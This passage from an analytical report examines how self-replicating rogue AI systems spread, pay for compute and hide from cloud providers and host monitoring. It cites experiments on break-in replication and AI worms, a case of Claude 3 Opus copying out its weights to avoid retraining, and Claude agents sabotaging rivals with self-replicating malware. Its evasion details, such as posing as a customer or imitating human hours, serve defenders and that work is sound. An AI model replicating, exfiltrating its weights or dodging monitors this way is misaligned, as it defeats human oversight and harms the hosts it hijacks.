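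Copies of one model also have the same weights, so a method that recognises or disables one may work on all of them. Conficker's copies were alike too, and its author responded to the blocking by releasing changed versions within weeks. A capable AI system might make such changes itself, perhaps differently on each host. That would reduce the risk of common-mode failure, but copies that change independently may lose the ability to work together. Neither botnet provides evidence about how self-modifying copies would behave, because people wrote every new version.

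Those people were also a target. Police can charge an operator, as they charged Bogachev, and an operator can lose interest or get scared. The Rendon Group suggests that publicity may have scared Conficker's author away from doing anything worse than selling fake antivirus software. An AI system that had escaped its developer might have no operator for the police to arrest, and responders could not expect publicity to make it stop.

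## What replication experiments show about surviving removal

Researchers have directly tested how well an AI system could copy itself, which Conficker and GameOver Zeus do not show. Early experiments gave the system access to another machine, and later ones required it to break in. The results provide much more evidence about making copies than about what happens when somebody tries to remove them.

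### From copying to breaking in

In a March 2025 test, 11 of 32 AI systems made a working copy of themselves after researchers gave them the access they needed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues' agents also had access from the start, which a rogue system looking for its next host would usually lack.

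Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added a break-in to the replication task. They put an agent on one server and a deliberately flawed web application on another. In a single prompt, they instructed the agent to break into the second server and install a model there, along with a harness and the software to run it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. Each application had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the usual protections, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. It also exposed login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do.

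| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
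| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Most of these figures rest on a few dozen runs. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47% for its success rate. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but a copy that refuses to continue also ends a chain of copies, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals are a weak protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

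Breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Its successor, Opus 4.5, gained full control in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, and produced six working copies. When the open-weight models failed late in the process, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of room for its working text. A better harness might fix both problems, so success rates against targets this easy will probably rise.

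The commercial models could not copy their own weights, which only their developers hold, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model. The resulting copy is Qwen, which has a much lower chance of success against the next target. To spread itself this way, Claude would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which Air and colleagues count as a further barrier for a rogue system.

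Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the results were less dramatic than they sounded. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considered the experiment closer to automated intrusion than to "machine life". The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at a vulnerable machine. This would be a serious objection to a claim that models tend to replicate unprompted, but the study measured only whether they can replicate.

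The evidence on whether models tend to attempt replication is mixed. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Attempts do occur when researchers create a particular trigger. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity to copy out its own weights, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

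### Copies that no longer need the original

A system can survive the removal of its first copy only if later copies can work and spread without it. Air and colleagues tested this on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, starting Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. It broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy spread to the Finnish machine in the same way, and the Finnish copy then spread to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy could still have continued when the researchers stopped it.

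Every copy had its own weights and ran its own inference, so switching off the Canadian machine would not have affected the other three. Responders would have had to work with three hosting companies. But the researchers had made each target reachable from the previous machine and named it in the prompt, so no copy had to search for one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

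A single chain is also weak evidence of how often such chains would succeed. If each step has a 33% chance of success, three in a row will succeed about 4% of the time. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The flaws differed between steps, so the decline may not mean that later copies were worse than the first. Still, at a 6% success rate, a copy would need to attack about 17 targets to expect one success.

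Most of those copies would also have needed a server with one or two large chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a worm that can use weaker machines too. When the worm takes over a host with a suitable chip, it installs an open-weight model there. Devices too weak to run the model send prompts to one of those hosts and act on the responses.

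The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They had given each machine a common, real-world vulnerability. In seven days without human help, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. (Guan and colleagues put the share of the network exploited at 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified.)

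Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine controls the worm, so removing one cannot stop its spread. But the weaker devices all depend on the hosts that run the model. Those hosts would be the obvious place to start a takedown, because clearing them all would leave the weaker devices with no model to query, at least until the worm reached another suitable chip.

The new worm could be harder to keep out after removal than earlier worms were. Microsoft's fix was enough to keep out the first version of Conficker, but the new worm works out an attack for each machine. It read published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. Responders who close one way in therefore can't assume that it has no other. The experiment doesn't show how many ways in a real network would offer, because the researchers planted the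 vulnerabilities themselves.

The worm also had expert help from Guan and colleagues, who built a harness that divided the attack into stages, kept notes for the model and supplied technical information that a small model would not know. They argue that small models did badly in earlier tests more because they lacked information than because they lacked reasoning ability. If they are right, a criminal with a good harness could do a lot with a small model. A rogue agent with only a general-purpose harness might do less well, unless it could write a better one.

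### Spreading over household devices

These experiments used chips that cost thousands of pounds and whose owners have reason to watch them. In October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic examined whether a model could spread across cheap household devices instead. Their report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes several separate tests, none of which included the whole process.

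In one replication experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and divided a model called Gemma4-26B-A4B among them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 200-token reply takes more than eight minutes. The researchers also asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set up inference on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight.

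The spreading test used eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. An AI agent started on one and had to copy files to the others, start a model on each and continue from there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices without password protection, and Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes the result as a best case for the worm.

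GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the emulated devices. Instead of copying itself, it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread. Tom's Hardware identifies the gap between the tests as the main weakness of the research, because the models small enough to fit on the devices could not reliably manage the whole sequence, and a model that could was too large.

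Scripps News reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In an outbreak, responders could therefore face later copies that are better at spreading than the ones they studied at the start. The notes would also leave a record on every host of what had worked, which investigators could read.

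Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's report an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He added in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that running a small model on cheap TVs does not amount to a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction. Martin's criticism is fair about the immediate threat, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not seen a full rogue replicator. But it is a less persuasive reason to dismiss the whole line of research, because the teams at Palisade and the University of Toronto sell no AI models and had already shown replication on stronger hardware.

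Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, because criminals already control huge numbers of infected devices without AI. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million, mostly Android TV boxes. Anthropic estimated that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. A rogue system that spread across two million such devices would gain little computing power, but responders would have a great many places to search for it.

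Zhou and Freeman projected that models with up to 30 billion weights could reach the ability needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026. They expected small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The projection extrapolates from past improvement on a general index of AI capability, so it assumes that progress on the index will carry over to replication. It does not address whether a small model could complete the steps at a useful speed on a TV box.

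The deadline had not arrived when Bonifacic wrote on 31 October 2026, and he still described self-replication as something to come. Whether the projection proves correct will depend partly on how it is tested. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, had already copied itself from server to server in May, but those servers had large chips, and Anthropic's projection is about devices without them. The clearest confirmation would be a small model that ran on cheap devices and repeated the whole sequence there, without a larger model directing it from elsewhere.

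### How fast the copies multiply

Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, there would be more than a billion after 30 hours, far more than there are suitable servers. Air and colleagues compare the copying time with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. This suggests that responders may arrive after the fastest growth is over and have to find every copy.

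The other experiments allow a rough calculation, using the removal threshold from the previous section.

| Experiment | Pace | Daily removal needed to shrink the population |
|---|---|---|
| Worm built by Guan and colleagues | From one machine to about 21 in seven days, an average doubling time of 1.6 days | About 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B at the speed of the TV boxes | 28–51 hours to set up inference (Anthropic's estimate) | 28–45% |
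| Gemma4-26B-A4B at the speed of the TV boxes | 71–150 hours (Anthropic's estimate) | 10–21% |

The worm probably spread faster than its average early in the week, since it had fewer targets left towards the end. The figures for the TV boxes treat set-up time as doubling time, which makes replication look too fast, because a real system would also have to find devices and many of its attempts would fail. Gemma4-26B-A4B would take longer still, since running one copy took 15 boxes.

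Responders have achieved removal rates in this range. When internet providers quarantined homes infected with Mirai, an earlier botnet of smart devices, they cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% where nobody notified the customers. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* takes both figures from Anthropic's report. At a steady rate, 92% in 14 days means removing about 16% of the remaining infections each day, which would shrink a population that takes longer than about four days to double. Without notification, the rate was about 9% a day, which would shrink a population only if it took more than about a week to double. Both rates are far faster than Conficker's decline.

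A rogue AI may be harder to remove than Mirai, which stayed in a device's memory and disappeared when the device restarted. A model saved to storage could return after a restart. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted by Scripps News, also points out that owners cannot fix many cheap devices and have to replace them. If a cleaned device still has the flaw, the same worm could infect it again.

Schneier expects AI to hijack such devices at unprecedented speed. That may be true of a powerful model working from a data centre, but Anthropic's estimates suggest that a model that has to run on the devices themselves would spread slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, a conventional worm can spread to tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. By the same article's calculation, an AI worm's agents would need a combined 6,300 years or so of work to infect two million devices. That work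 would be shared among a growing number of copies. A population that doubled every five days and lost no members would pass two million in about 15 weeks.

### Experiments without defenders

None of these experiments appears to have included defenders who searched for the copies and removed them. Air and colleagues' targets had no defensive layers, and Anthropic did not test real security controls, according to Tom's Hardware. In the worm experiment, network controls kept the worm from escaping, but nobody was assigned to clear infected machines. A real worm might not get the full week that this one had.

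Zhang and colleagues' termination task came a little closer to a real takedown, since it tested whether an agent would replace what it had lost. But responders would also try to find out where the replacements came from and close the account used to pay for them.

In another Anthropic experiment, the opponents did fight back, but they were other AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some gave up, while others worked out that their instructions conflicted and stopped fighting. The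 Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

This shows that current agents, when interfered with, can use countermeasures that nobody asked for, including self-replicating ones. It is weak evidence about a takedown, because the rivals had equal abilities and similar access, whereas a cloud provider can switch off the machine from outside.

The replication experiments produced several signs that defenders could have looked for. Air and colleagues' agents moved up to 119 gigabytes of weights at a time, started new inference software and used the chips heavily. A simple detection rule might still miss some copies, because the agents varied their methods from run to run, or raise many false alarms, because ordinary AI companies move large models between servers every day. Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders, according to TechRadar's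 *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. A worm that spreads quickly has to send multi-gigabyte files to one device after another, and it can reduce that traffic only by slowing down.

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help their worm cover its tracks or reduce its traffic. This probably had little effect on the figure of 20.4 hosts, because nobody was looking for the worm, and hiding might even have slowed it down. The omission does matter when applying the result to a defended network, where security staff might have stopped this worm early but a version built to hide might have lasted longer. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

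AI systems have had difficulty staying on a machine even when nobody was trying to remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the separate skills that replication requires, and models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to keep access to it. Air and colleagues' runs ended too soon to test whether copies could stay on a machine, since a copy counted as a success once it had answered one request. Anthropic's statement that a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" because it has no central point is an inference from the design, since nobody tried to shut one down.

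A team could run that experiment, because Guan and colleagues plan to make their test network public and are arranging for vetted researchers to request access to the worm. The team could release the worm on the same 33 machines, let defenders start work after a day or a week, and count how many copies remain. They would need to repeat the test with several groups of defenders, because defenders differ in skill.

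## Acquiring credentials, money and computing power

Clearing all 33 machines on that test network would eliminate the worm, because it could not spread anywhere else. On the internet, a rogue system could defend itself by replacing the copies that responders remove, for as long as it could obtain logins, money or machines.

Suppose a system can start s new copies a day, and responders remove a fraction r of its copies each day. The number of copies then levels off where gains equal losses:

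N = s / r

If the system starts five copies a day and loses 20% of them daily, the number of copies levels off at 25. Doubling the rate of removal would lower this to about 12. Stopping new copies from starting would lower it to zero, and even at the original rate of removal, the number would fall from 25 to one in about two weeks.

### Access, money and computing power

A rogue AI system that has credentials, money or computing power can often use any one of them to get the others. Credentials such as passwords and keys give access to accounts. Money includes bank balances, credit and cryptocurrency. Computing power is the chips and memory that a copy of the system runs on.

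In the dentist's case, a leaked password removed the need for money because the provider billed the dentist. Access can also provide money directly. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an owner may have given an agent a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service. The agent can use money to rent servers and open new accounts. Computing power can also be used to earn money. A running copy can do paid work, and Alibaba's ROME agent, covered in a later section, used training chips to mine cryptocurrency. A running copy can also gain access by breaking into another machine.

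If responders take away only one of these resources, the system may therefore recover it. If the dentist had changed the password after the agent had put some money aside, the agent could have rented a server elsewhere. But such substitutions take time and leave records of payments and login attempts for investigators to find.

### What a hundred copies would cost

In November 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed Nvidia's H100 chip at $4.50 an hour on demand. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines, is this size. Running one copy all year would cost

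$4.50 × 24 × 365 = $39,420

or $108 a day, and 100 copies would cost about $3.9 million a year.

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract is cheaper, at $2.35 an hour in March according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Nebius also rents out cheaper "preemptible" chips, which it can take back when it needs the capacity.

| Kind of rental | Price per hour | One copy for a year | 100 copies for a year |
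|---|---|---|---|
| On demand (Nebius) | $4.50 | $39,420 | $3.94 million |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $20,586 | $2.06 million |
| Preemptible, lowest price (Nebius) | $0.79 | $6,920 | $0.69 million |

The discounts have drawbacks for a rogue system. The preemptible price can change every 15 minutes, and the copy may lose its chip at any time. To get a long-term discount, a customer has to sign up as a company and talk to Nebius's sales staff, who can then ask who the customer is.

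Larger models cost much more to run. A copy that needed thirteen H100s, like the 500-billion-weight model in the first section, would cost about $512,000 a year at on-demand rates. Storing the same model's weights would cost only about $164 a year at Nebius's standard rate. Lack of money therefore limits running copies far more than stored ones, and a system that had run out of money could still have copies in storage.

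To cover its costs, a copy on one chip would have to earn $4.50 for every hour it ran, or $13.50 per hour of paid work if it found only eight hours of work a day. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will compete well on tasks within their abilities because they can afford to work for much less than a person. This is plausible for a small model but less so for one on thirteen chips, which would have to earn $58.50 for every hour it ran, although the same chips can handle several jobs at once.

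There is little evidence of actual earnings. The essay mentions agents that have tried prediction markets, gig work and launching cryptocurrency tokens. Many failed and some succeeded, but hype makes the successes hard to judge, because one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported on a bot that had applied for 278 jobs, but this doesn't show that it earned anything.

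A takedown would also raise the amount each copy has to earn per working day. Suppose a new copy spends its first three days looking for work. If responders remove it after ten days, it has seven days to earn ten days' rent, so it has to earn $154 on each of them. If they remove it after four days, it has to earn four days' rent, $432, in one day. Responders who can't find every copy might still make the system unprofitable by finding copies sooner.

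Even a system with plenty of money cannot replace a lost machine if none are available to rent, and SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand rental capacity had sold out. Prices can also rise. Nebius charged $3.85 an hour for an H100 until it raised the price on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The increase added about $569,000 to the yearly cost of running 100 copies.

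### Stolen computing power

Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on machines it had broken into, so it didn't have to rent computing power. But the owner of stolen computing power can take it back.

How soon that happens depends partly on who pays. If a system uses a stolen cloud login, the rent goes on the victim's bill. One H100 at Nebius's price would add $3,240 in 30 days. A dental practice would notice this at once, but a company that spends $200,000 a month on cloud services would see a rise of 1.6%, which staff might put down to a busy month. If the system hijacks a machine that the victim owns, there is no rental bill, but the victim's programs may run more slowly.

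Many attempts at theft would also fail. If a system ran 100 copies on stolen machines and owners reclaimed each machine after ten days on average, it would need to steal ten new machines a day to keep all the copies running. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate against easy targets, it would have to attack about 30 machines a day. Real targets would probably be harder, and any of the attacks could alert somebody. Renting would avoid this risk but cost $10,800 a day.

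### Cutting off a harness-only replicator

A replicator that copies only its harness doesn't need large chips. Nebius's smallest ordinary server costs from $0.06 an hour, or about $526 a year, and *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some hosting companies offer basic servers for free. The other main cost is inference.

A rogue AI that runs on a model provider's service depends on that provider more than on any other supplier. If 100 copies all use the same provider, the company can stop them all by cutting off their access, without finding any of their servers.

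The system might get around this by opening a new account, which requires a new identity and means of payment, but the provider's staff would already know what to look for. Switching to another model provider would help more, unless the two companies shared alerts. Running an open-weight model on a rented chip would remove the need for a model provider, but would raise the cost of hosting each copy from $526 to $39,420 a year.

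Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on malicious users who have already switched to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. A rogue agent would have to arrange the switch itself before losing its only model, because without one it could not work out what to do next. After that, it would depend on a fallback already in place or on help from a copy with another supplier.

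Switching may also make the agent less capable. *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026) said that only the most sophisticated models could then work as long-running agents, but predicted that others, including open ones, would catch up. Qwen3.6-27B's chain of copies two months later suggests that small open models can already do some of the work, though it doesn't show that they could earn enough to pay for a chip.

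### Where responders can cut the supply

| Choke point | Who controls it | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Cloud providers, payment firms | New accounts in false names | A stolen account belongs to a real customer |
| Payment controls | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Payments for servers and inference | A victim or supporter may be paying |
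| Credential revocation | Account owners, cloud providers | Logins with stolen passwords or keys | The system may have other credentials |
| Abuse detection | Model providers | Inference for harness-only replicators | Copies with their own weights never contact the provider |

Card companies can block a card fairly easily. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, and *Personality Self-Replicators* expresses uncertainty about how difficult it would be to shut down a token completely. New tokens are so easy to issue that agents might switch to them faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. But a token pays for a server only if the hosting company accepts it or somebody exchanges it for money, so responders can also intervene at either step.

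An agent could also ask supporters for money. The essay describes one developer who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them. Payment controls would do little to stop such a person, who can pay the agents' bills with an ordinary card in his own name.

An agent that breaks into an account with a leaked password may find or create other keys there. Besides revoking the password, responders therefore need to check everything the account could reach or issue after the break-in. If they revoke keys one at a time, the agent may be able to use those that remain.

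A model provider looking for abuse has an advantage because it sees requests from many copies of an agent. Copies of one OpenClaw agent start with the same personality file, so they may send the provider very similar text. Their requests would become less alike as the copies added to their files, and the essay warns that agents could disguise their requests.

Rogue copies are even harder to detect among many legitimate agents. Suppose a provider serves a million legitimate agents and 100 rogue copies, and has a test that catches 99% of the rogue copies but wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate agents. It would flag 99 rogue copies and 1,000 legitimate agents, so only about one flagged account in eleven would be rogue. Closing every flagged account would cut off 1,000 legitimate customers, but investigating first would let the rogue copies keep working during the investigation.

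The essay recommends that hosting companies also prepare to detect servers that frequently contact model providers, and that financial firms decide when to ask agents for more proof of identity. Combining such signals would help with false alarms. For example, an account that resembled a known rogue agent and had also just changed its payment card twice would deserve attention before accounts that showed only one of these signs.

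Cutting off only some of a rogue AI's resources may leave responders with a harder problem. Suppose 100 copies have come to differ from one another, and five have found a way to pay their bills that responders haven't blocked. The other 95 stop, but any new copies will come from the five and inherit their files. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares this to evolution. Agents that are better at getting resources would become more common, even if none had planned it.

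### Do cloud companies have to identify their customers?

US officials have drawn up several rules on identifying the users of computing power, aimed mainly at foreign hackers and Chinese companies. The broadest began with an executive order of January 2021, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign users of US cloud services. The department published its proposal three years later. According to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), US providers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers complied too. They would also have to report transactions that could help a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

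*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, recorded the proposal's text in March 2025. The proposal was not binding at that time, and its status since then is uncertain.

One objection was privacy. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital-rights group CDT, points out that providers would have to ask American customers for documents too, to find out who was foreign. Providers would keep foreign customers' card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and the internet address and time of every login. CDT supported the aim of preventing malicious use but wanted providers to collect less data and keep it for less time. These payment and login records are among the most useful a provider could have for a takedown, because they could help police connect accounts in different names.

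The Commerce Department published a rule with a narrower purpose on 19 November 2026. It took effect immediately, and the department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The department had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

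Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The supplier must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls this a "know your customer" component, but the check is for links to a restricted country. A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient screens remote users.

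The November rule would rarely catch a rogue system. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million units is roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which puts the threshold at about 760 chips. A hundred copies of the system with one chip each would use 13% of that. Even a fleet above the threshold would trigger the rule only if it used the account of a company from a restricted country, because a rogue system has no headquarters of its own.

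The 2024 proposal would have been more useful, but it would not have kept the agent out of the dentist's account, which belonged to a real customer in good standing. Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts, so they would matter most after responders had closed the stolen accounts and the agent was looking for replacements.

### The leash argument

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Several security specialists told Sabin they doubted this. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, based his objection on supply.

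Lee argued that an ordinary botnet can hijack devices at little continuing cost, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while somebody has to pay for the computing power to run an open-source model. Either dependency, he said, offers a clear means of control that has never existed for botnets.

The budget supports Lee's point about cost. A rogue system with only 100 small copies would owe $10,800 a day, while the operators of GameOver Zeus controlled at least half a million machines without renting chips for them.

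An AI system can also steal computing power, as in Palisade's experiments, which its director, Jeffrey Ladish, discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. An open-weight model on a hijacked server has no provider that could refuse it service and no rent to pay, so neither of Lee's cases covers it.

This eases the constraint, but a hijacked machine is useful only if it can run the model. About 40 H100s would match the computing power of the two million hijacked TV boxes in Anthropic's example. Renting them at Nebius's price would cost about $1.6 million a year, so each box would save the system 79 cents a year. Hijacking servers with H100s would provide the same power from far fewer machines, but their owners are more likely to notice.

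Lee's argument is therefore more convincing for large models than for those that fit on one chip. It will weaken if small models improve, because more of the world's computers could then run a capable copy. Theft would weaken it too, because a rogue system that stole banking passwords, as GameOver Zeus did, could pay for rented computers until a bank or a victim stopped the payments.

Dependence on a commercial model also restrains an agent only if the company is monitoring what its models do. According to Sabin, Amodei's prediction appeared to draw on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents depended on a commercial model, but OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time and had switched off their safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's activity for misuse.

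## Hiding model workloads from cloud providers and host monitoring

A copy that runs its own weights on a rented server never contacts a model provider, so no safety classifier screens what it does. The company that rents out the server may be the only organisation able to notice it.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) uses interviews and privacy policies to describe what cloud providers record about their customers. The table compares these findings with what the owner of a hijacked machine could learn.

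| Information | Cloud provider | Owner of a hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, card details, and the address and time of each login, much of which a customer can falsify | No customer record, only traces of the break-in |
| Hardware and hours used | Known from billing, and very hard for a customer to alter | No bill to check |
| Power and network traffic | Usually measured, to keep the service running | Available to an owner who measures them |
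| Processor and memory use | Recorded by some providers | Available to an administrator |
| Code, data and weights | Normally off limits, by design | Open to inspection |

Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud provider could easily close an account, but could not identify and stop a particular model, even one behaving like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Privacy law limits how providers can use even the information they have. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, so it may not be allowed to search its billing records for rogue systems.

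Confidential computing restricts providers further by keeping a customer's program and data inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the provider's administrators cannot read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested this on ordinary processors and an AI chip, and argues that it is currently the only practical way to protect a language model from administrators and other customers. A hospital has good reason to want that protection. But if the copy on the dentist's account had run this way, the provider's staff might have been unable to read its weights and logs. They would still have had the account and billing records, and could have switched the server off.

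Another privacy measure, disabling chip telemetry, removes information that defenders could use. AI chips continuously report their power use and temperature through telemetry. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier research in which one user of a chip used these readings to work out what family of model another user was running. Nvidia responded by recommending that operators disable telemetry in confidential computing and on chips divided among several users. This protects customers from one another, but some of the most promising methods of detecting hidden workloads rely on the same readings.

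### What the owner of a hijacked machine can see

A machine's owner can search its disk and list its running programs without anyone's permission. But many owners never look, and an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to falsify the results.

Measurements taken from outside a machine are more trustworthy than the machine's own reports. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared a desktop computer's reported power use with readings from a smart plug. An office could do the same, and its router could record traffic that a compromised server left out of its own logs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that records kept by the core of the operating system are harder to alter than an agent's own logs.

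When a system uses a stolen cloud login, the provider and the account owner each have only part of the information needed to detect it. The dentist's provider could see a busy server but had no reason to think it wasn't the dentist's. The dentist knew nobody at the practice had rented a server, but had no sign of one until the bill came.

### Unseen, or mistaken for a customer

A system can conceal that it is running a model, or it can run the model openly while posing as a legitimate customer.

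A rogue AI can go unnoticed on a neglected computer but hardly on a rented one, because the provider meters every hour of use. It can much more easily pass for an ordinary customer. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of AI computing by 2026, up from a third in 2023. In a data centre full of inference, a rogue copy looks like the workloads around it. This is even more true inside AI companies, and a later section covers METR's findings on rogue deployments there.

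Most proposals for monitoring data centres are designed to detect workloads much larger than a rogue copy of a model. Heim and colleagues want to identify the training of the most advanced models, which uses tens of thousands of chips, so they suggest filtering by size and ignoring the vast majority of workloads. This filter would miss a rogue copy running on one chip, or even thirteen. Providers could instead look for customers who use unusually large amounts of inference, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says it is unclear whether misuse would involve enough inference to stand out.

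Power use shows how busy a model is, but reveals little about who is using it. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) measured an H100 chip running a small Llama model. The chip's power draw rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed high while the model wrote its answer, and fell when it finished. An agent that worked all night might produce a steadier pattern than a public chatbot, but so would an insurance company processing claims overnight. Bollinger and colleagues rate round-the-clock activity as a weak sign of a rogue agent because an agent can easily imitate human working hours.

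### Why most alarms would be false

Model providers looking for rogue agents would get many false alarms, and the problem grows as rogue copies become rarer. Suppose that one workload in 100,000 is rogue, and that a cloud provider has a detector that catches 95% of rogue workloads and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate ones. Let π be the share of workloads that are rogue, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

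P(rogue | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

which comes to 0.94%. Among ten million workloads, 100 would be rogue and the detector would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one person would need more than five years to get through them.

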